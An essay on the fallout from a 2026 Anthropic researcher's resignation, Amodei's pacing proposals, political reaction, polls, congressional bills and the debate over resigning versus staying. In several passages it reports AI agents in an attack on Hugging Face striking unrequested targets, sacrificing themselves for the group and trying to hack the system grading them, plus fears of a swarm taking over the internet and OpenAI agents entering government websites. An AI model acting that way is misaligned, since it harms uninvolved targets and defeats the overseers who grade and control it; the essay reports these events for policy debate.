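Coxon expressed some hope in the posts. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it more realistic for American companies to agree to slow down, though preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He considered the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure they were under but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake.

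People still working at Anthropic then publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, the head of another Anthropic safety team, who said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

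In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had made alarming claims before. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check. It is higher than the 5% the typical researcher gave in Grace's surveys, but people who choose to work on alignment were presumably already more worried than most before they started. The editors at Axios told readers that such warnings were vague and impossible to assess, but still thought it reckless to ignore people who can see models the public cannot.

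### Amodei's essay

The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei's response to the resignation: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the system grading them. The attack did little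 damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Some bank regulators already work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
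2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China, and find ways to verify that everyone complies.

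Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two would now be well worth having. Supporters of the 2023 pause letter could reply that the companies might have used the time to write the safety rules they still lacked in 2026.

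In January, Amodei (2026) had been much less sympathetic to public alarm. He complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, that their language sounded like religion or science fiction, and that a backlash had been inevitable. Coxon's language was hardly milder than theirs, but by September anyone warning about AI escaping control could point to a real incident.

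Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea of pacing that weekend. He wrote that competition did not justify recklessness and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops AI too, also responded favourably. Neither they nor Amodei proposed to stop. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, and paddo complained that Amodei had agreed with the whistleblower and then published "a plan to keep building".

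### Why this warning spread further

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements of this kind since 2023. Some had also appeared on X, so their audiences can be compared.

| Who resigned | When | Views on X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in two days |
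| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million in five days |

View counts overstate readership because people scroll past posts and may see the same one several times. This should inflate all three figures, so it can't explain why Coxon's is 28 times Leike's.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was already angry about data centres, the huge buildings of computers that train and run AI. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, hardly anyone outside the industry thought about data centres. In February and March 2026, three polling series found opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about electricity prices, and Gallup found that people would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data centre. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania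 had moved to restrict construction. Voters in this mood were more willing to believe something bad about AI companies.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People were just as angry about data centres in July, when more than 1,100 employees, many of them far better known than Coxon, signed a statement about the same danger and got much less of a reaction. Coxon's own actions probably explain some of the difference. He wrote in plain words under his own name, whereas the July statement was about governance tools. He also gave up shares in the company, telling Axios that he had left two months before any of them would have become his and so had nothing to gain from raising its value (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). His colleagues' replies then gave reporters a second story the next morning.

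Luck may have played a large part too. Lichtenberg cites research on information cascades, in which people stop relying on their own judgement and copy those who spoke first. Suppose everyone has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, and people state their opinions one after another. If the first two agree, the third person should go along with them even if that person's own hunch differs, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. One time in nine, the first two are both wrong and the whole crowd follows them. A true claim can set off a cascade as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence of whether he is right.

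In 2023 a British prime minister quoted the extinction statement in a speech, which Fortune (2026) overlooked when it called the 2026 warning the first about AI to go truly mainstream. The American political response was certainly faster in 2026. Within about two days Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had favoured light regulation of AI, called the risk "scary as hell". The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

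The response also counts against one version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about warning too early. If three years of warnings without a catastrophe had made people stop listening, Coxon should have found a smaller audience than Leike did. But AI had become much more capable in the meantime and had just attacked a company, and advocates can't count on similar circumstances every time they issue a warning.

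### The president and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

On Monday 14 September President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He said that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, that only China was happy about it, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). He accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The same day he called Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang, who had already described the risks as overblown, put the president on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that the robots would not take over.

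Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that Trump had put fear of AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. This gave his supporters a familiar way to think about a subject many had barely considered, and it made the subject a question of loyalty to him. Someone who believes AI risk is a hoax invented by the president's enemies has little reason to examine the details of the attack on Hugging Face.

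Officials focused their criticism more narrowly on effective altruism and the organisations promoting AI safety. A Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, the president's adviser, called the organisations he thought were behind that push the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that they were using donors' money to seek rules that would handicap America against China. He and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, timed for the elections.

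Effective altruism was a convenient target because its alleged connections to AI companies and AI-risk advocates are partly real. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, recalls that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had already damaged the movement's reputation. But Dario Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist, and many of the people who signed the July statement may have no connection with the movement. Sacks and Michael were now attacking AI-risk advocates from the right by tracing their ideas to an unpopular movement, much as Gebru and Torres had done from the left.

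The administration opposed regulation before the September publicity. Trump had cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, and Basu calls him an accelerationist from the start. The Pentagon had also been trying to label Anthropic a security risk, in a dispute that began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. But the timing and personal tone of the president's posts were clearly a response to the warnings, and he may find it harder to change his mind after calling the whole thing a hoax in capital letters.

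### Was the alarm a sales pitch?

Some critics of the warnings had no connection with the White House. Ben Goertzel, the AGI developer who had rejected the "Scary Idea" in 2010, alleged in a September post about Coxon that the alarm was an orchestrated campaign. An older and more common charge is that talk of doom helps to sell AI by implying that it is very powerful. Andreessen had added in 2023 that chief executives wanted regulation to protect them from smaller competitors.

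Some facts support the critics. The warnings came close together. OpenAI's leaders published theirs only days before Coxon's, and Amodei's came four days after Coxon's. Amodei also took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July statement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. The company was about to sell shares to the public and was talking of a market worth $30 trillion. If every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei himself wrote that the leading developers need not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. Karpf thinks Amodei's essay was right about the danger of a commercial race, but objects to letting the people running it set its pace.

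The charge that the warnings were a coordinated sales pitch fits some of the evidence badly. Coxon accused his own employer of recklessness and gave up his shares. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for controlling its future products, which would be an odd way to promote the company shortly before a sale of shares. People in the industry had all watched the same attack in July, so they might well have spoken up within a few weeks of each other without coordinating. Trump's own argument also contradicts the sales-pitch theory. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, while other critics think these leaders want regulation because it would protect them.

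Executives may well be both sincere and self-interested, and the same company can contain both kinds of people. Knowing their motives would help a reader decide how far to trust what they say, but it would not settle whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could tell us more about that, and anyone who suspects a sales pitch has good reason to want them there.

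### Who was behind the backlash?

Tyler Johnston directed the accusation of orchestration back at the people making it. He is on one side of this dispute, having founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tries to hold AI companies to their safety promises. OpenAI subpoenaed his group in 2025, which makes it hard to dismiss him as an ally of the industry.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warned about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a non-profit that tests AI models, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator), and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated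 for some time, but each became much more common just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

Johnston found that much of this came from an overlapping set of accounts with links to the White House, the AI industry and its political committees. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political group the firm helps fund. The White House reposted the Pentagon's slogan. Johnston also found active critics with no known connection to the industry, including a few on the left who consider the warnings hype.

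Johnston's study is good evidence of who was posting, but weaker evidence that they coordinated. Critics who had never spoken to each other would also have posted more in the week when everyone was discussing the subject. The timing of the warnings is weak evidence against Coxon and Amodei for the same reason. To show a concerted campaign, Johnston would need something like evidence of payments, shared instructions or identical wording. He chose accounts because they promoted the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. He also didn't do the same count for the other side, though he accepts that many well-funded groups are working hard to spread warnings about AI.

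### What voters thought

The best evidence that the September events reached ordinary people comes from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats. Johnston reports that the firm found the salience of AI rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. The firm compared its own readings over time, so differences in question wording between firms can't explain the rise. But if salience was very low to begin with, AI could still rank far below other issues, and it is too early to know how much of the rise will last.

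From 24 to 28 September, a larger poll questioned 2,140 adults. It was run by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

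Majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was moving too quickly. The margin of error for a single party is probably around five points, so the true Republican share might be slightly under half. Still, ten days after the president had told his supporters that the danger was a hoax, he had evidently not persuaded most of them that AI was moving at the right speed or too slowly. Only 31% of adults approved of how he was handling AI.

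About eight in ten adults also said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. Similar shares of both parties wanted it to promote innovation. Respondents did not have to choose between these aims, as lawmakers would. The parties disagreed more about the environment and about competition with other countries.

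A single poll can't show whether opinion became more polarised in September. By May, Republicans had already become much more favourable than Democrats to AI companies, so some of the 22-point gap probably dates from before Coxon's resignation. Voters can also take years to follow their leaders, as they did on climate change, so a poll two weeks after the president's posts may have been too early to detect their effect.

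At the end of September, leaders were clearly quarrelling, while voters differed much more mildly. Even the leaders did not divide neatly by party. Cruz and Trump are both Republicans, and Altman had met Trump on the sidelines of the party's convention just before calling for the government's help with pacing.

### An accord and a new name

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, the president met at the White House with the heads of the companies that had provoked them. He and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

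That is a fair description of a voluntary agreement, but the accord did have some substance. Amodei later wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. He also praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Within weeks, an administration that had publicly denied the danger had accepted part of two of his three steps. The publicity may have given it a reason to appear active before the elections, though the attack on Hugging Face would have been a reason to act in any case.

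On the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence"; he preferred "Super Intelligence". In AI safety, superintelligence means a machine far more capable than people, and more than 100,000 people had signed a statement in 2025 asking for a ban on developing it. Someone who adopts the president's term may now think the signatories want to ban chatbots. Drexler lost control of the word "nanotechnology" when better-funded people began to use it for something else, and the same could happen to "superintelligence" if the new name catches on.

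On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) reported that it is a team of four under Jay Clayton, a former head of the US financial markets regulator. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump's post, in which he said the force would keep America ahead of the world and protect the interests of all Americans, and did not mention losing control of AI.

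### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides had been preparing for the congressional elections of 3 November. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules. This gift makes it harder to treat Anthropic as a neutral source of warnings, though Leading the Future's donors have an equally clear interest in playing down the danger.

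The elections were a poor test of either group's influence. Political committees tend to support candidates who are likely to win anyway, so a long list of winners is little evidence of influence. They can also pay for advertisements about prices or immigration, and a victory won that way doesn't show what voters think about AI. Neither party had much of an advantage on AI going into the elections. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Candidates therefore had little to gain on the issue by emphasising their party, and perhaps more to gain by having a policy.

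### Three proposals in Congress

In November Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to list five elements he thought a law should contain: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace the most advanced systems in general. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. By then Anthropic had kept at least one of his promises by starting to work with embedded evaluators.

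Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which the industry had been trying to get rid of since 2025.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
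- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

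The SAFE AI Act goes much further than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed two years earlier. Its evaluators and limits on speed resemble Amodei's proposals closely enough to suggest that his essays had some influence, though legislators could have taken both ideas from the same advisers he did. It is impossible to say how much Coxon influenced the bills. Sanders was working on a pause before the resignation, and any legislator who read about the attack on Hugging Face had a reason to propose legislation. The thread probably led more legislators to take up the subject, and to do so sooner.

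None of the three bills is law, and a president who calls the danger a hoax could veto any of them. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might become able to take over the internet sooner than that, within six to twelve months. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

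## Should worried AI researchers resign and speak out, or stay?

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon that AI could kill everyone, but kept working at Anthropic. In the autumn of 2026, people who shared Coxon's fear argued over which of them had made the better choice. Few people know how to work on making advanced AI safe, and much of that work happens inside the companies that build it. A researcher who resigns to warn the public loses access to the most advanced models, while one who stays has to speak more carefully and may still be discounted by outsiders.

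Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers among people worried about AI, named the position he disliked in an essay called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It makes three demands of people who take seriously the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend:

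- Their companies must stop, even if they expect competitors to carry on.
- Employees should quit, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable, and even if they think their employer is better than its rivals.
- Their countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect a country like China to keep racing.

Alexander objects that SURA comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

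### Plan A and plan C

Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls plan A, but he doubts it will happen. Many people agree with him. Two of the most common objections Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* are that America would never do it and that China would never do it.

Plan C is what Alexander wants to fall back on. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises it in his reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026):

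1. The companies that care about safety race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree on a pause among themselves. There may be only one such company by then.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

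The plan works only if the leading company is full of people who will insist on steps 2 and 3. If those people have all resigned, a company may reach the critical point first and see no reason to stop. If a careful company shuts down its research, a careless one takes the lead. Alexander therefore thinks SURA sacrifices plan C for a slightly better chance of plan A, and suspects it hurts plan A as well.

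He says SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that plan C has almost no chance of producing a safe AI, that racing to superintelligence is wrong whatever the consequences, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that plan A will probably fail, which means many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on plan C. But he thinks reasonable versions of SURA would probably help plan C too, since better-informed politicians, for example, would be useful under either plan.

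The economics blogger Nicholas Decker supports Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026). He argues that companies can reduce the danger by paying for more monitoring or by delaying when something looks risky, but only if they are ahead. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason than Coxon to hurry. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

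### Buterin's reply

Buterin published his reply on 28 November and said he had "medium confidence" in all of it. He has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, and he mainly objects that plan C contradicts what Alexander taught him.

In the 2010s Alexander wrote that people should prefer asymmetric weapons, meaning methods that work better for those who are right. Careful argument is asymmetric because it is easier to argue well for something true. Violence is symmetric because it works as well for bad people as for good ones. Buterin adds that people on both sides of a conflict usually believe they are right, and often both have a point. He mentions the wars between Catholics and Protestants and a bitter dispute among Bitcoin users over how large its blocks of data should be. People who crush their opponents because they are sure of their cause can therefore do great harm without being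 selfish.

Building the most powerful AI first is a symmetric weapon, because any company can tell itself that it is the responsible one. Buterin compares Alexander's essay with a crudely nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. Alexander is much more thoughtful, but Buterin thinks both men's plans amount to saying that the good guys should build it first.

Buterin traces both to a shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area from a "large-coalition" to a "small-coalition" outlook. Roughly, people with the first outlook seek arrangements that most of humanity, including their rivals, could accept. People with the second want a small group they trust to gain enough power to do good on everyone's behalf. Buterin also blames the small-coalition outlook for several weaker points in Alexander's essay. The distinction helps explain why he sympathises with companies in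 China and elsewhere that let anyone download their models, and why he can't take seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers" (companies that train their models on the outputs of stronger ones). If AI will be as important as the industrial revolution, he finds it natural to want all of humanity to share it.

The argument works well against adopting plan C as a general rule. If each of four companies thinks it is the careful one, all four speed up and none gains a lead. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, since the company most optimistic about its own carefulness sets the pace for everyone. But the argument is less useful to a company that has already offered its rivals a deal and failed to get one.

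Alexander focused on that case in his answer, which Ben Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He said he was entirely in favour of bargaining, but that nobody should press the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and would not ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He hates war but would not ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

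Pace replied with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and some citizens arm themselves to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory is good for Ukraine, whereas in another of Pace's examples the weapons would wipe out humanity whoever fired them. Which set seems more apt therefore depends mainly on how likely a careful company is to keep control of a superintelligent machine. Alexander's comparisons will seem natural to someone who puts that chance at 60%, and Pace's to someone who puts it at 2%, but neither set helps to estimate it.

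### A pause that can end

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a leading company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes the research if its rivals do not follow. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its staff, so it could still try plan C.

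Irving points out that getting a company to promise to pause if others pause is not always easier than getting it to pause first, though the promise sounds safer for the company. A company that has made such a promise must judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses first can also define the pause to suit its own teams.

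His proposal answers much of "Against SURA", but it applies to companies. An employee who resigns can't easily return after six months if nobody else has followed.

### Can the company hire someone else?

*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) argues that refusing to work at an AI company achieves nothing. Plenty of talented engineers want the job, so the company will hire somebody just as able who doesn't care about human extinction. An insider can also influence decisions and steer research towards methods that might work on much more powerful systems. If the company later does something intolerable, the insider can resign then, preferably with colleagues. Halberstadt advises people to state publicly, before they start, what would make them leave.

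This argument is fairly good for safety staff, because a less worried replacement would choose different problems. It is much weaker for someone like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. If an equally good engineer takes over such a job, the company doesn't slow down, but it doesn't lose its lead either. Researchers can be easy to replace and plan C can still collapse if they leave only if the company can't replace their concern about safety.

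Opponents of staying also doubt that ordinary safety work helps. They say companies need well-behaved models before they can sell them, so making current models behave better mostly speeds the companies up. They add that it may prevent a minor disaster that would frighten governments into acting. Halberstadt thinks independent researchers should take this debate seriously when they choose their projects, but he doesn't consider it a reason to turn down a job somebody else will take.

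### Would there be a lead to spend?

Plan C needs a lead large enough to be useful. In June 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critic writing as CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. A month might be worth more than it sounds if AI systems are doing most of the research by then, but the companies behind will have similar systems.

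Even a company with a long lead might not use it to work on safety. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) is also sceptical, noting that the heads of these companies signed the extinction statement in 2023 and then sped up. They also released stronger models within weeks of endorsing a slower pace. Those releases are weak evidence, since companies prepare a model months in advance, but the three years of speeding up before them are stronger evidence.

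Companies have made smaller sacrifices, such as pausing some tests after the attack on Hugging Face. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. But none of the leading companies has yet given up a lead for safety, so plan C relies on them doing it for the first time when the stakes are highest.

### Are insiders believed, and for how long?

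Because Coxon had given up his shares, it was hard to accuse him of advertising, but people who stay can't offer that proof. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) defends them by pointing out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. To show that experts outside the companies are worried too, it cites a 2024 survey by Grace and her colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

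If independent experts already say this, the public can hear it from people without shares even if no employees resign. But outsiders can't report what executives say in private, or whether a company is following its own safety rules. Coxon's warning was also much more credible because Hubinger, a current employee, could confirm it. If all the worried staff had left a company, nobody there could confirm the next warning from someone who resigned.

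Within two days, Coxon's resignation was at the top of *The Wall Street Journal*'s website and dozens of politicians were calling for new rules, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). Three weeks later the companies signed their accord at the White House. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), James Görgen criticises the accord for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Congress was still discussing bills in December, but new incidents had helped to keep attention on the subject. In late September, for example, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into the websites of two US government agencies.

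Antonin compares Coxon with Frances Haugen, who had faced the same choice five years earlier over Facebook's research on teenage girls. Unlike Coxon, who offered only his own account, Haugen brought thousands of internal documents, and she testified to the Senate within weeks. The Senate didn't pass a children's online safety bill until July 2024, and the House let it lapse that year. If her case is a fair guide, attention may last long enough to produce a hearing but not a law.

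Some advocates complain that specialists never prepared the public for warnings like Coxon's. Donors and universities have built up research on AI safety and policy for years, but hardly anyone has explained to ordinary people what the danger is and what they could do about it. Companies write their incident reports mainly for regulators and business partners. The complaint seems justified, since most people in Engagious' focus groups that summer hadn't heard of the OpenAI incident described to them. A resignation can frighten people for a week, but somebody else has to explain what they can ask their representatives to do.

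### An invented example

Suppose a safety researcher must choose between resigning now and staying for two years. The numbers here are invented. Her work does 10 units of good a month, or 240 over the two years. If she leaves, a replacement does some share of that good. The publicity from her resignation does 20 units of good for each month it lasts. The table shows how much better (+) or worse (−) it is for her to leave.

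| Share of her good that a replacement would do | Attention lasts 1 month | Attention lasts 3 months | Attention lasts 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | −4 | +36 | +216 |
| 50% | −100 | −60 | +120 |
| 10% | −196 | −156 | +24 |

With these numbers, she should stay if attention lasts a month and leave if it lasts a year. How easy she is to replace matters only in the middle column, where leaving is better if a replacement would do more than 75% as much good as she would.

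But most resignations get far less attention than Coxon's. If only one in five attracts any, the average value of a year of attention falls from 240 units to 48. She should then leave only if a replacement would do at least 80% as much good.

It might also be better to wait. If her resignation would draw just as much attention in a year, staying until then would halve the useful work she gives up. This supports Halberstadt, but someone who can always resign next year may never do it. That is a good reason to announce the conditions for resigning in advance.

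None of this helps if people disagree about whether her work does good. Suppose she makes models more capable instead. Coxon would presumably count that as harm, and on that view she should leave in every cell of the table. A supporter of plan C could count the same work as good because it keeps a careful company ahead. The two could give her opposite advice even if they agreed about replaceability and attention.

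People can sometimes narrow such disagreements. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026), two writers who started on different sides revised their statements in private until neither wanted further changes, and their positions moved much closer.

### Does it matter who the allies are?

People who leave to raise awareness need allies with large audiences, and many of those are partisan. AI safety groups have mostly avoided them for fear of polarisation. The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks this is a mistake now that regulating AI companies is popular. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (Lovely, 2026), he argues that a politician who takes up a popular cause looks better for it, and that the cause doesn't look worse. He gives several examples:

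- President Trump backed down over tariffs and over what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis, although the criticism of both was intensely partisan.
- Republicans attacked President Biden's handling of the border, which was unpopular, and this did not make him want a looser policy.
- When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing cars' number plates, many right-wing users of X wrote that they disliked him but that he was right.

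Lovely would fund groups on the right as well, and expects few of them to refuse money because the donor also supports the left. He thinks Trump may be the only person who can bring about a pause, and that Trump will act only if voters come to care much more about the issue.

These examples show that partisan attacks don't always make a leader refuse to back down, but voters could see higher prices and crowded border crossings for themselves. They have to take someone's word for the danger from a future AI, which makes them more likely to follow their party, as many did on climate change. The tariff example may even count against Lovely's argument. Trump suspended many of his tariffs in April 2025 after a sharp fall in the bond market, so investors were pushing him in the same direction as his critics. But Lovely expects Trump to believe that an AI pause would hurt share prices.

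A president can also drop a tariff alone, but a new AI law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, which would require support from both parties. Republican senators might find it harder to support a bill that their voters associate with Sanders. Still, avoiding partisan allies had not kept the subject out of party politics, since Trump had already called the danger a hoax and blamed Democrats for it.

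*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that humanists should lead the opposition to the AI industry instead of effective altruists, because the movement's ties to the companies are too strong and some of its members are too willing to let AI inherit the future. Some people in AI safety similarly complain that effective altruists helped build two of the leading companies and then worried too much about phrasing instead of saying what they thought.

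The movement has a real conflict of interest, because some of its members and donors could become very rich from Anthropic's planned share sale. They might then find it harder to support a law that halved the company's value. But the same connections also give the movement people who understand the technology and can find out what the companies are doing. Williams' charge is also hard to square with Alexander's claim, which Mowshowitz disputes, that effective altruists and their circle had reached a consensus in favour of SURA. A movement whose members can't agree on whether to work for AI companies or resign from them is probably too divided to be either the industry's ally or its main opponent.
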